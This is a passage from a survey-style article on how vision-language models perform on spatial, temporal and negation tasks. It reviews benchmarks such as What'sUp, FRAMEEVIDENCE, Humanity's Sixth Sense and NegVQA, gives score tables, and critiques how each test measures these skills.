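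Marking each object's role in the picture also helps. In *SEER*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models find the two objects, then showed them a copy of the picture with a box marked "S" around the subject and one marked "O" around the reference object. Accuracy on 2,434 spatial questions rose by 4.4 to 11.8 points for three models. Some of that gain comes from other parts of the method, which also crops the picture and sometimes takes the answer directly from the boxes' positions.

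Song and colleagues tested ten open models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer. On the coloured shapes, five of them, including Pixtral, got every question and every pair right, so they can tell which object has which role in a simple scene. The errors appear in photographs, where the objects are harder to find.

### Whose left?

A model that never confuses the roles can still give an answer that someone else would call wrong, because "left" depends on a frame of reference, the viewpoint used to judge direction. Suppose a photograph shows a parked car facing the camera, with a bicycle beside it on the right side of the picture.

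| Frame of reference | Where is the bicycle? |
|---|---|
| The viewer's | To the right of the car |
| The car's own | To the left of the car, on the side of a driver's left hand |
| The surroundings', with "forward" defined as the direction from a house at the left edge of the picture to a tree at the right edge | In front of the car |

All three answers are correct. In ordinary English, people use the first two, often without saying which. The second works only for things that have a front, such as cars, people and armchairs. A plate has no front, so "left of the plate" normally means the viewer's left.

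If the car turns to face away from the camera, its left is also the viewer's left, but "in front of the car" now has two meanings. To the viewer it means between the car and the camera, while to the driver it means on the far side, near the bonnet.

What'sUp always uses the viewer's frame of reference. This seldom matters for mugs and plates, but a model that used an armchair's own left could lose points for a reasonable answer. Li, Du and colleagues found that some labels in VSR, a 2023 test of spatial statements about photographs, use the object's frame instead, which explains some of their viewer-centred method's errors on that test.

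A spatial test is fairer when it states the frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) moves one object in a circle around another and asks whether it is to the left, to the right, in front or behind. Some questions state a frame of reference and others don't. The questions without one show which frame a model assumes by default, and the expected default differs between languages.

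*FRAMEEVIDENCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can change frames of reference on request. Each group in this part of the benchmark has two to four views of one scene and three questions about the same two objects. One question asks for the direction from a camera's viewpoint, one from the viewpoint of a named object, and one along an axis of the surroundings. The three questions share the same images and four answer options, but their correct answers are never all the same. A model passes a group only if it answers all three questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve in about one group in 64.

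GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most test groups, five of 48, with two worked examples in the prompt. With three examples, it answered 50.0% of all the benchmark's questions correctly, its highest score, but completed only three groups. Claude Fable 5.1 completed between none and three, depending on the number of examples, and nine of the ten unmodified open models completed none.

As with role reversal, an all-or-nothing score exaggerates the failure somewhat. A model that got half of its answers right at random would get every answer right in 1/8 of the groups, or six out of 48. Luo and colleagues also compared the answers in pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same direction for both frames in 115 of 144 pairs, although the correct directions always differed, so it largely ignored the instruction about the frame. GPT-5.6 Sol, with three examples, changed its answer in 94 pairs, so it evidently responded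 to the change of frame, but it got both answers right in only 27.

Several features of the test make these figures hard to apply to ordinary photographs. A model has to combine several views before it can apply any frame, and a failure to combine them looks the same as a failure to switch frames. The questions are in Chinese. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with low reasoning effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 could write only 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room to work through a rotation. When the researchers repeated a GPT-5.6 Sol run that included no examples, keeping everything the same, 46.5% of the answers changed, while accuracy stayed at about 45%. The human score of 98.4% comes from one person who answered a sample of unrecorded size.

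### What the encoder keeps and the score misses

A low score can mean that the model lacks the information, or that it has it but the test didn't elicit it. *Readout Blindness* distinguishes these cases for contrastive models. A "readout" is whatever turns a model's internal features into an answer. CLIP's usual readout condenses the whole image into one vector and compares it with the caption's vector.

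Li, Du and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and replaced the readout:

1. Take the features of each small patch of the image, before the model condenses them.
2. Measure how well each patch matches the word "mug" and how well it matches "plate".
3. Average the positions of the patches, giving more weight to better matches. This gives an estimated centre for each object.
4. Subtract one centre from the other. If the mug's centre is at 0.3 of the picture's width and the plate's at 0.7, the difference is −0.4, and the minus sign means that the mug is on the left.

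The method has no trained parts. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent. For the last column, the researchers paired each caption with an unrelated picture from the same test, so any accuracy above chance there would have to come from the text.

| Test | Chance | CLIP's usual score | New readout | New readout, unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome, left/right | 50 | 49.6 | 90.5 | 49.0 |
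| COCO-spatial | 50 | 45.3 | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| What'sUp, subset B | 50 | 53.7 | 93.2 | 52.3 |
| What'sUp, subset A | 25 | 27.0 | 31.6 | 25.7 |

On the first three tests, the features that had seemed useless for telling direction were enough for more than 90% accuracy, and the last column shows that the wording did not help. The same control gives a very different result on the VALSE items that swap two participants, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 93.3% with the right photographs and 88.5% with unrelated ones.

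Subset A is the exception. The new readout often misjudged where the objects were, and a table that fills much of the picture is hard to reduce to one point. With features from SigLIP 2, the readout reached 74.3%. CLIP's features also contain the information needed for subset A, at least in a larger version of CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 uses that version's encoder unchanged, and it scored 69.9% on the same four-way choice in the earlier study by Li and colleagues. They also trained a copy of LLaVA-1.5 that received only CLIP's one-vector summary of the image. It scored 44.2% on left and right in subset A, compared with 84.5% for an otherwise similar copy that received all the patches. The patches therefore contain the directions, but the summary either loses them or holds them in a form that the language model couldn't use.

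Because CLIP's image encoder keeps the objects' positions, retraining it is the wrong place to start fixing CLIP's failure on What'sUp. A better encoder would be needed if the positions were lost, since no language model attached to the encoder could recover them. Kamath and colleagues had already tried training CLIP on captions paired with copies in which the preposition was reversed. CLIP learned to narrow the choice to the two versions but couldn't learn which was right, even on its own training data. This fits the diagnosis that the problem is how CLIP compares image and text.

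CLIP's features indicate which patches look like a mug, but the researchers supplied the patches' coordinates and the rule that a smaller horizontal coordinate means "left". The encoder therefore preserves evidence for the relation, but the relation is worked out outside it, so the result doesn't show that CLIP understands "left". The near-chance result still accurately describes what someone gets when searching a photo collection with CLIP's usual score.

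The choice of readout matters as much for generative models. The table gives percent accuracy on subset A, where each item has four options.

| Model | Readout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Probability of each candidate answer | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Written answer | 44.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Probability of "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows each caption | 69.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Probability of each candidate answer | 67.9 |
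| Qwen3.6-27B | Written answer | 99.4 |

The third figure comes from Li and colleagues and the rest from *Readout Blindness*, so the prompts differ as well as the readouts. Still, LLaVA-1.5's scores on the same photographs range from near chance to well above it. A low score from one readout is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect a relation. A high score from any readout is much better evidence that it can, provided that the score falls to chance when an unrelated picture replaces the photograph.

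### Floor plans from photographs

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, gives an AI agent a whole task and plenty of time to show what it can do. The agent receives about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and must produce a floor plan that shows the rooms, their relative sizes and the doorways between them. Each agent works through 50 apartments in turn. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512 and GPT-6 Astra 0.497.

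A program compares each plan with the true one and combines six measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overlap in which rooms connect to which | 50% |
| Number of doors in each room | 20% |
| Overall density of connections | 10% |
| Number of rooms | 10% |
| Number of doors | 5% |
| Orientation | 5% |

The overlap is the number of connections that appear in both plans divided by the number that appear in either. If the true plan has five connections and the agent draws five, four of them correctly, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

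The task resembles parts of VSI-Bench because no single view contains the answer, and it is much harder than placing a mug beside a plate. An agent has to recognise the same doorway from two sides and fit the rooms together. The result is good evidence that the best current models have some usable sense of layout. It is compatible with *FRAMEEVIDENCE*, because the two models that did best in that study score well below the human baseline on this task, at 0.336 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.419 for Claude Fable 5.1. The study did not include the stronger models on the floor-plan leaderboard.

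The tie with people is less certain than it sounds, because the human baseline covers only 12 of the 50 apartments, and those may have been easier or harder than the rest. A score of 0.586 also means that people, like the agent, did only moderately well. The agents keep a notepad from one apartment to the next, and the best ones use it to record how apartments are typically laid out. Such notes are a sensible aid for an architect, but they also let an agent guess some connections without finding the door in any photograph, since bathrooms, for example, usually open onto hallways. Testing agents with only a list of the rooms would show how much this guessing contributes, but Andon Labs reports only a random baseline.

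The scoring also doesn't test left versus right, the relation What'sUp began with. The program compares two plans in every quarter turn and mirror image and accepts the best fit. A rotated plan is still correct, but a mirrored plan also gets full marks, even though every left and right is swapped.

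## Before and after: time in still images

A photograph shows one moment, so it can't show the order of events, only traces of earlier ones, such as a puddle, and hints of later ones, such as a raised bat. COCO's instructions largely kept earlier and later events out of its captions, so researchers have to write new items to test models' understanding of time. These items come in three kinds.

| Kind of item | What the model sees | Example | What it takes |
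|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | One picture | What happened just before this? | Visible clues and knowledge of how events usually go |
| Comparison | Two or more pictures | Which picture came first? | Matching things across pictures and knowing which way they change |
| Reading | One picture | Is it evening? | Reading a clock or judging the light |

A person can be able to infer how a scene looked earlier without being able to tell the time. For example, a child who can't read a clock can still tell that a half-melted snowman used to be taller. Some benchmarks nevertheless combine these skills in a single "temporal" score.

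### Inferring what came before

*VisualCOMET* (Park, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) contains inferences about 59,356 film stills. For each still, one worker chose a person and described the person's action, location and intention. Two other workers then watched short, sped-up clips from just before and after that moment. Each wrote two to four things that might have happened before and two to four that might happen next. The clips were meant to prevent true but useless statements, such as that the person first had to be born.

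Park and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on different inputs to write such sentences. Three raters, who saw only the still, then judged whether each sentence was likely. The table gives the percentage of sentences that most raters accepted.

| Input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Still only | 42.9 | 34.8 |
| Written description of the event and place | 54.9 | 42.9 |
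| Still and description | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| (Sentences written by the workers) | 83.8 | 76.0 |

The description-only score measures how much a model can infer about time once someone has put the scene into words. It is not a blind baseline, because a person wrote the description while looking at the still. Adding the still raised the scores by 8 and 13 points. The low score for the still alone probably reflects the weak vision of 2020 models as much as any trouble reasoning about time.

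The raters judged whether a sentence was plausible, not whether it was true. They rejected about a quarter of the workers' sentences about what came next, even though the workers had seen the clip. A model that always predicted the usual next event could therefore outscore a model that correctly predicted an unusual event.

Park and colleagues' opening example shows how far an inference can go beyond the visible evidence. A man in the water clings to a statue, struggling to stay afloat. They infer that his ship may have started sinking and that he may eventually be washed away. The picture supports the inference that he is in trouble, but it doesn't show a ship. A language model that read only "a man is struggling to stay afloat" could also suggest a shipwreck, because people in that situation were often on a boat beforehand.

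The same problem arises when inferences become captions and foils. "The man has just fallen into the water" is easy to tell from "The man has just finished his lunch" because only the first fits the situation. A stricter item needs two captions that suit the scene equally well and a visible detail that decides between them. Suppose a woman in a swimsuit stands beside a pool, and the captions are "She has just been swimming" and "She is about to have her first swim of the day". If her hair is wet, the first is much more likely. A second photograph of her with dry hair would reverse the answer, so a model that always chose the more common caption would get one of the two wrong. To get both right, a model would have to use the fact that swimming makes hair wet and detect whether hers is.

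### Comparing moments

With two pictures, a model can look for what has changed. TemporalVQA, a benchmark that Mohamed Fazli Imam, Chenyang Lyu and Alham Fikri Aji published in 2025, tests this with two tasks. In one, the model sees two frames from a video and says which event happened first. In the other, it estimates the time between two pictures, with options that range from seconds to years. GPT-4o got about 70% of the time estimates right. On the ordering task, the researchers showed each pair in both orders, and GPT-4o was right both times for less than half of the pairs. With only one order, a model that always chose the picture shown first would get half the items right.

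The time estimates are harder to interpret. If one picture shows a building site and the other a finished building, anyone who knows how long construction takes can reasonably answer "years". A model might guess this from the building site alone. Testing the model with only one picture per item would show how many items require a comparison.

*MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses longer sequences. It has 2,646 multiple-choice questions about sets of real-life pictures, and 542 of these concern time. In one task, the model has to put surveillance pictures in order, which requires recognising the same people from one picture to the next. In another, it sees a run of frames and picks the next one. The wrong options come from before the run or from much later.

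The two sources of wrong options test different things. A frame from much later may look quite different, so a model can often reject it by comparing the scenes. A frame from just before the run may look as similar as the correct one, so the model has to identify the direction of the action.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, scored 41.7% and 35.8% on the temporal questions, compared with 79.8% for people and 20% for guessing. GPT-5 scored 78.9% on analogy questions, well above the 57.7% that people scored, so its weakness wasn't general. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 12.2% on time, below chance. It may have favored the wrong options or failed to give usable answers.

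The gap between GPT-5 and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Li and colleagues discarded every question that three small models all answered correctly, but they applied no similar filter for people. The human scores come from 12 students who answered questions from a sample of 210. Three of the seven kinds of reasoning have the same human score to two decimal places, which suggests that each score is based on few answers.

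### Reading clocks and daylight

A model can read the time from a clock in a picture without inferring anything about events. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, include such items in ConVBench, a benchmark with two related questions about each picture. For its temporal category, they searched COCO's captions for words such as "clock", "watch", "sunset" and "evening". GPT-4.1 then wrote the questions, and people corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

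A model gets full credit only if it answers both questions correctly. Jing and colleagues also report "consistency", the share of pairs where the model gets both answers right or both wrong. Their figures for the temporal category can be broken down further, in percent of pairs.

| Model | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6 | 16.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
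| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.2 | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.8 | 39.8 | 18.4 |
| Random guessing between two options | 25 | 50 | 25 |

GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage on questions it had written itself. High consistency means little on its own, since DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, a small open model, had a consistency of 59.2% but did not get both questions right for any picture.

Getting only one question right doesn't always mean that a model contradicted itself, either. In one example, the first question is "Is it afternoon according to the clock?" and the second asks whether the time is closer to lunchtime or midnight. The correct answers are "yes" and "lunchtime". Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" and "lunchtime", which Jing and colleagues present as conflicting. The first answer is wrong, but the two are compatible because both would be true at eleven in the morning.

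If the clock in that picture has hands, the model would also have to use the daylight to tell that it is afternoon, because the hands are in the same position at 1 a.m. and 1 p.m. Some other items in the category may not involve reading the time at all, because the instructions to GPT-4.1 also asked for questions about earlier events and what happens next. The category's score therefore mixes reading with inference, and a model that reads clocks perfectly could still lose points for predicting the wrong next event.

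### Why video doesn't settle the matter

Unlike a still image, a video shows one event following another. But a model may be able to answer a question about a video without using the order of events, or without the video at all.

In 2022, Jie Lei, Tamara Berg and Mohit Bansal trained a model on a single randomly chosen frame from each video. On standard tests of finding videos from descriptions and answering questions about them, it matched or beat models trained on several frames, though it combined several frames at test time. One frame is often enough to recognise that someone is cooking or playing tennis, and many questions require little more. Lei and colleagues therefore proposed tests using short clips of actions where the order of the frames matters more.

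Newer models can often answer questions about a video without seeing any frames. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave seven models the questions and answer options from three video benchmarks without the videos. They report that 40% to 60% of the questions could be answered from the text alone, but these figures are raw accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. The table gives four models' scores on Video-MME, the most general of the three benchmarks, along with the usual correction for guessing among its four options.

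| Model | Correct without video (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 29 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 44 |

The problem is still substantial after the correction, and it grows as models improve. Video-MME's developers had tried to filter out questions that a leading model could answer without seeing the video, but a filter based on an older model misses questions that a newer one can answer that way.

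Even a question containing "after" may give away its answer. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples, from a widely used set of training questions, asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it. The correct answer, that it becomes more colourful, is suggested by the word "decorated". In other examples, the model can use general knowledge (a person descending a cliff relies on a rope) or rule out silly options (a cook is unlikely to pour oil onto the floor).

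Such questions also seem to be bad training material. GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of the questions in that training set without the pictures or videos. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the full set and another on only the questions GPT-5-mini had missed. With 64 frames per video, the model trained on the smaller set averaged 59.5% across the three benchmarks, compared with 53.3% for the model trained on the full set. Going from 32 to 64 frames raised the smaller-set model's average by 1.0 point and lowered the full-set model's by 0.6.

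#### Testing order itself

A blind baseline shows whether a question needs the video, but not whether it needs the frames in order. One way to test that is to shuffle the frames. If a model gets 80% of the questions right both with the frames in order and with them shuffled, it isn't using their order. A drop in accuracy is less conclusive, because a shuffled video looks unlike ordinary training data and may confuse the model.

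Reversing the frames avoids some of this confusion. A clip of someone opening a door looks much like someone closing it when played backwards, so the correct answer to "Is the person opening or closing the door?" changes. A model that ignores frame order will give the same answer both times, so it fails if the test requires both answers to be correct. The method works only for actions that look natural in reverse, so it can't be used for an action like pouring milk.

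*Vinoground*, a 2024 benchmark, gets a similar contrast from pairs of real clips. It follows Winoground's design, with two videos and two captions that describe events in different orders. For example, one caption might say that a man eats and then watches television, and the other might reverse the order. A model can't solve such an item from the wording alone or from a single frame of the man eating. GPT-4o, the best model in the original study, chose the right caption for both videos about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for people and 25% by chance. These scores are now two years old, so they don't show how current models handle order.

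### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released the benchmark with its partner Elorian in October 2026. It has 522 tasks about things that a picture or video implies without showing, and 134 of them concern time and cause.

| Type | Question | Images | Videos |
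|---|---|---|---|
| Retrodiction | What has already happened? | 40 | 10 |
| Extrapolation | What will happen next? | 31 | 20 |
| Mechanistic causality | What is physically causing the current motion or change? | 10 | 23 |

The tasks on mechanistic causality are about the present. The remaining 101 are about before or after, and 71 of those use a single image. All of these are inference tasks.

Models answer in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against a list of required points. People scored 93.1% on the whole benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. On the tasks about time and cause, people scored 97.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. Scale Labs, the company's leaderboard site, has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4% overall, but each model's score has a margin of error of about four points, so the 1.8-point gap doesn't show that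 it is better than GPT-6 Astra.

The human score is high partly because reviewers dropped any task whose answer they disagreed on. Only 522 of 3,466 draft tasks passed all three rounds of review. The review also addresses the main weakness of *VisualCOMET*, because accepted answers had to follow clearly from the evidence. Without the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% overall and 9.5% on time and cause. The open format helps keep these scores low because there are no answer options to eliminate.

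GPT-6 Astra gained 17.9 points across all 234 video tasks when the limit rose from 10 frames to 500. Half of the videos last more than 76 seconds, so ten frames can easily miss a brief event. The gain may come from including one decisive frame, so it isn't evidence that the model used the order of the frames.

A breakdown of the models' mistakes suggests many had little to do with time. In 42% of the failures on extrapolation, the model misjudged which way something was facing. A model that wrongly labels a parked car as facing the camera will predict the wrong direction when the car pulls out, even if it has learned that cars usually drive forwards. Errors about motion or the order of events caused 14% of the failures on extrapolation and 20% on retrodiction. Most of the other failures on retrodiction came from misidentifying a person or object, misjudging which way something faced, or missing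 a decisive clue.

Guo and colleagues also ran models inside agent programs that let the models re-examine the media, for example by zooming in. On a subset of the benchmark, this raised accuracy on retrodiction by 18.9 points, so the models had often missed evidence that was already in the picture. Increasing reasoning effort was a less reliable way to improve accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's retrodiction score fell from 64% to 50% when its reasoning effort was raised one level above "high", then rose to 56% at the maximum. With 50 tasks and one attempt at each, the 14-point fall amounts to seven tasks and may be partly due to chance.

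## Reporting bias: what people leave out of captions

COCO's instructions told workers to leave earlier and later events out of their captions. Even without such instructions, people leave out much of what they assume readers already know or don't care about. For example, they rarely mention that a man has two legs, but they do mention it when he has only one. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls the resulting mismatch between text and reality "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs nearly four times as often as "breathed".

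In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that VLMs struggle with space, counting, time and negation because people leave these out of captions. They reason that models don't learn them because the training text rarely contains them.

### Why captions leave these things out

The argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 proposal that speakers follow unspoken rules, or maxims. They say as much as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have evidence for (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and try to be clear (manner). Someone posting a picture from a stadium therefore writes "at the game today!" and doesn't mention that 37 people are standing behind the field.

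The same reasoning covers all four skills:

- **Counting:** "A group of cats" takes less effort than "six cats" and tells most readers all they want to know.
- **Space:** "A cat left of a dog" gives the cat special importance and leaves open whose left is meant, so people write "a cat and a dog". They are more willing to give a position when one object is smaller and easier to move, as in "a poster above a bed".
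- **Time:** If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to say that the ball will fall, and where it will land is a guess.
- **Negation:** Nobody looking at a picture of a dog and a cat has a reason to write that it contains no parrots.

All of this assumes that nobody has asked the caption writer for particular details. A writer who knows that the reader wants a count will give one, so the theory predicts that different instructions will produce different captions.

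### How often the training text contains them

Kamath and colleagues searched several collections for keywords, such as "left of" for space and "before" for time. Many matches were irrelevant ("jeans under $25"), so they read 100 matches for each skill in each collection and estimated

true share = share of texts with a keyword × share of the sampled matches that really show the skill.

In LAION-2B, a collection of web images with their captions, 8.8% of captions contain a number from two to ten. In a sample of these captions, about a fifth used the number to describe a visible count, so the estimated share of all captions that do this is 1.7%. The table shows the estimated true shares in percent.

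| Text | Space | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO captions | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5's training text | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo's training text | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions.

The keyword lists are short, so some of these figures are too low. The spatial list has only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". It leaves out "behind" and "above", and the researchers dropped "on" because on the web it mostly appears in phrases like "on sale". The negation list has only "not" and "n't", so it probably misses many negations. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott, 2016) found that those two forms make up about 30% of the negations in Flickr30k's captions, where "no" is the most common. But even with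 a much longer list, it found negation in only 0.54% of COCO captions. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found "no", "not" or "without" in 0.93% of LAION-2B's. The exact percentages are uncertain, but negation is clearly rare.

### Four tests and their scores

Kamath and colleagues adapted an existing benchmark for each skill. In every test, the model has to find the caption or number that fits a picture.

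| Skill | Source | Items | Chance (%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | What'sUp, subset A | 412 | 25 | "On", "under", "left of" or "right of" |
| Counting | CountBench | 507 | 11.1 | A number from 2 to 10 |
| Negation | VAW, a set of objects labelled with attributes | 800 | 25 | Which attribute the object does *not* have |
| Time | ControlledImCaps, a set of paired pictures | 200 | 50 | "Before" or "after" an event |

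The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the 19 models.

| Model | Space | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP (ViT-H/14, larger) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
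| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP scored near chance on the spatial tasks and not far above chance on the temporal ones. Its counting scores may be inflated because CountBench's pictures come from LAION, which these versions of CLIP were trained on. The human scores come from pairs of experts.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models have nearly solved What'sUp but still make mistakes on other spatial tests. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 scored 76% on "left of" and 83% on "right of". In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), GPT-6 Astra answered 92.8% of questions about relative position correctly but only 27.4% of those about distance.

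### Why "not" lowers a good model's score

CLIP's negation scores are far below chance. For example, a picture of a shiny red parked car might come with four captions, saying that the car is not red, not shiny, not parked or not blue. Only the last is true. A model that ignores "not" picks the caption whose adjective best matches the picture, so the better it recognises the car's attributes, the more likely it is to pick a wrong caption. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP, which got an item right only when it had misjudged the attribute.

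In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the same problem in generative models. They used GPT-4o to rewrite 7,379 two-choice questions about pictures to include a negation, such as "Who did not write this book?" Qwen2-VL-72B, the best of 20 models, scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and made most of their errors because they lacked specialist knowledge.

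These figures give a rough estimate of how often the model overlooked the negation. If it answers a share *a* of the plain questions correctly and ignores "not" in a share *p* of the negated ones, its score on the negated questions is

*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*.

With *a* = 0.922 and a score of 0.727, *p* is about 0.23. A few of those cases are faulty questions, since about 3% of a checked sample was negated wrongly.

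The formula also shows how a better model can score worse. If a model ignores "not" 90% of the time, raising *a* from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers its score from 42% to 18%. Zhang and colleagues saw hints of this in some model families, where scores fell as models grew and rose again at the largest sizes.

Newer small models still make many errors on negation. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* that LLaVA-OneVision2-8B scored 73.2% on NegVQA and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.6%. On questions that imply a negation without using "not", "no" or "without", Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.5%, which is about chance. Adding the question's general pattern and a one-sentence strategy to the prompt raised this to 67.6%, so in some cases the model had seen enough in the picture but misread the question. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

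Models also seem to handle negation better when it applies to an object's presence than to one of its attributes, since even small generative models did well on VALSE's existence items.

### Does scale help?

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on 80 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects, errors fall steeply as models and training sets grow. More computation didn't reduce errors on spatial and temporal tasks, and it reduced them only very slightly on negation, where the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

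This is good evidence that collecting more ordinary captions won't fix contrastive models. The estimates of what it would take to reach human accuracy are less reliable, because they extend fitted curves far beyond the data, and the spatial curve fits poorly even within it. The result also doesn't directly apply to generative models. LLaVA-1.5's spatial score was 37.6% with 7 billion parameters and 61.7% with 13 billion, although both versions were trained on the same image-text data. Its other three scores changed by five points or less.

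A version of CLIP trained partly on foreign captions translated into English did worse than the English-only version on every test except negation. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things. But the lower scores are only indirect evidence, since the added captions may have changed the training data in other ways. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) looked at captions directly and found that Dutch and German writers also use negations, sometimes for the same pictures as English writers. That supports the claim, but only for three closely related languages.

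### Asking people for what they leave out

To test the prediction about instructions, Kamath and colleagues had crowd workers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. COCO's instructions ask for none of the four skills, those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (part of Molmo's training data) ask for counts and positions, and the researchers' own ask for all four. The table gives the percentage of captions that showed each skill.

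| Skill | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

With 100 captions for each set of instructions, the difference between 8% and 14% could be chance, but the jumps to 52% and 44% could not. Workers mostly added only what the instructions requested. Even among 50 captions required to be at least 50 words long, none contained a negation or anything about time, though 25 gave a count and 10 a spatial relation. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because it changed the instructions but kept the same photographs. People can clearly supply this information, so they leave it out of ordinary captions by habit.

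Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to collect a full training set this way, so they ran a small experiment on counting instead. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Fine-tuning on an equally large set with only 6.9% counting examples raised the score to 50.7%. The difference between the two resulting scores is 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 items.

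### Does rarity explain the scores?

Among the models with open training data, those trained on more text about a skill often score higher on it, but not always. Molmo's training text has more counting and negation than LLaVA-1.5's, and Molmo scores higher on both. Molmo also scores higher on space and time, although its text has only about half as much of either. This may be partly because Molmo's training also included object coordinates, which a keyword search doesn't count.

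Rarity can't fully explain why contrastive models fail. LAION-2B has about 2.08 billion captions, so even 0.1% of them is about two million spatial examples, far more than LLaVA-1.5 was trained on. Targeted training also failed to fix CLIP's trouble with prepositions on What'sUp, although CLIP's image features already keep the objects' positions. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) similarly argues that the failure on negation comes partly from how models compare images with text. Kamath and colleagues themselves note that contrastive training lets a model ignore a rare word when the rest of the caption is enough to identify the picture.

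X-ray reports often say what is absent, so a model trained on them should handle negation well if the main problem is that negation is rare in training text. Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025), in *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, tested a contrastive chest X-ray model on searches for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The model often returned images showing the condition when the query said there was none. The test used only 70 images and one condition, but the result suggests that rarity alone does not explain why models mishandle negation.

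The developers of GPT-4o, o1 and the other closed models don't publish their training data, so the models' scores can't be used to confirm or refute the explanation. The scores do show that the gap can close. Captions written for the purpose, a stronger language model or, for o1, reasoning before answering could have closed it.

### A skill or a format?

When targeted training data raise a model's score, the model may have learned only how the test works. LLaVA-1.5's extra counting examples came from TallyQA, which asks for a number, as the counting test does. The researchers also chose 1,000 examples for each number from two to ten, the same range as the test. A model with a rough sense of quantity and a habit of answering "2" could score higher after training on this balanced set without counting any better.

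Experiments on negation show how much the test format can matter. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) used a program to add negations to millions of captions and trained CLIP on the result. They then tested the model on COCO photographs in two ways. In the search tests, the right photograph had to be among the first five results. In the multiple-choice test, the model had to pick the true caption out of four. The table gives scores in percent.

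| Extra training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
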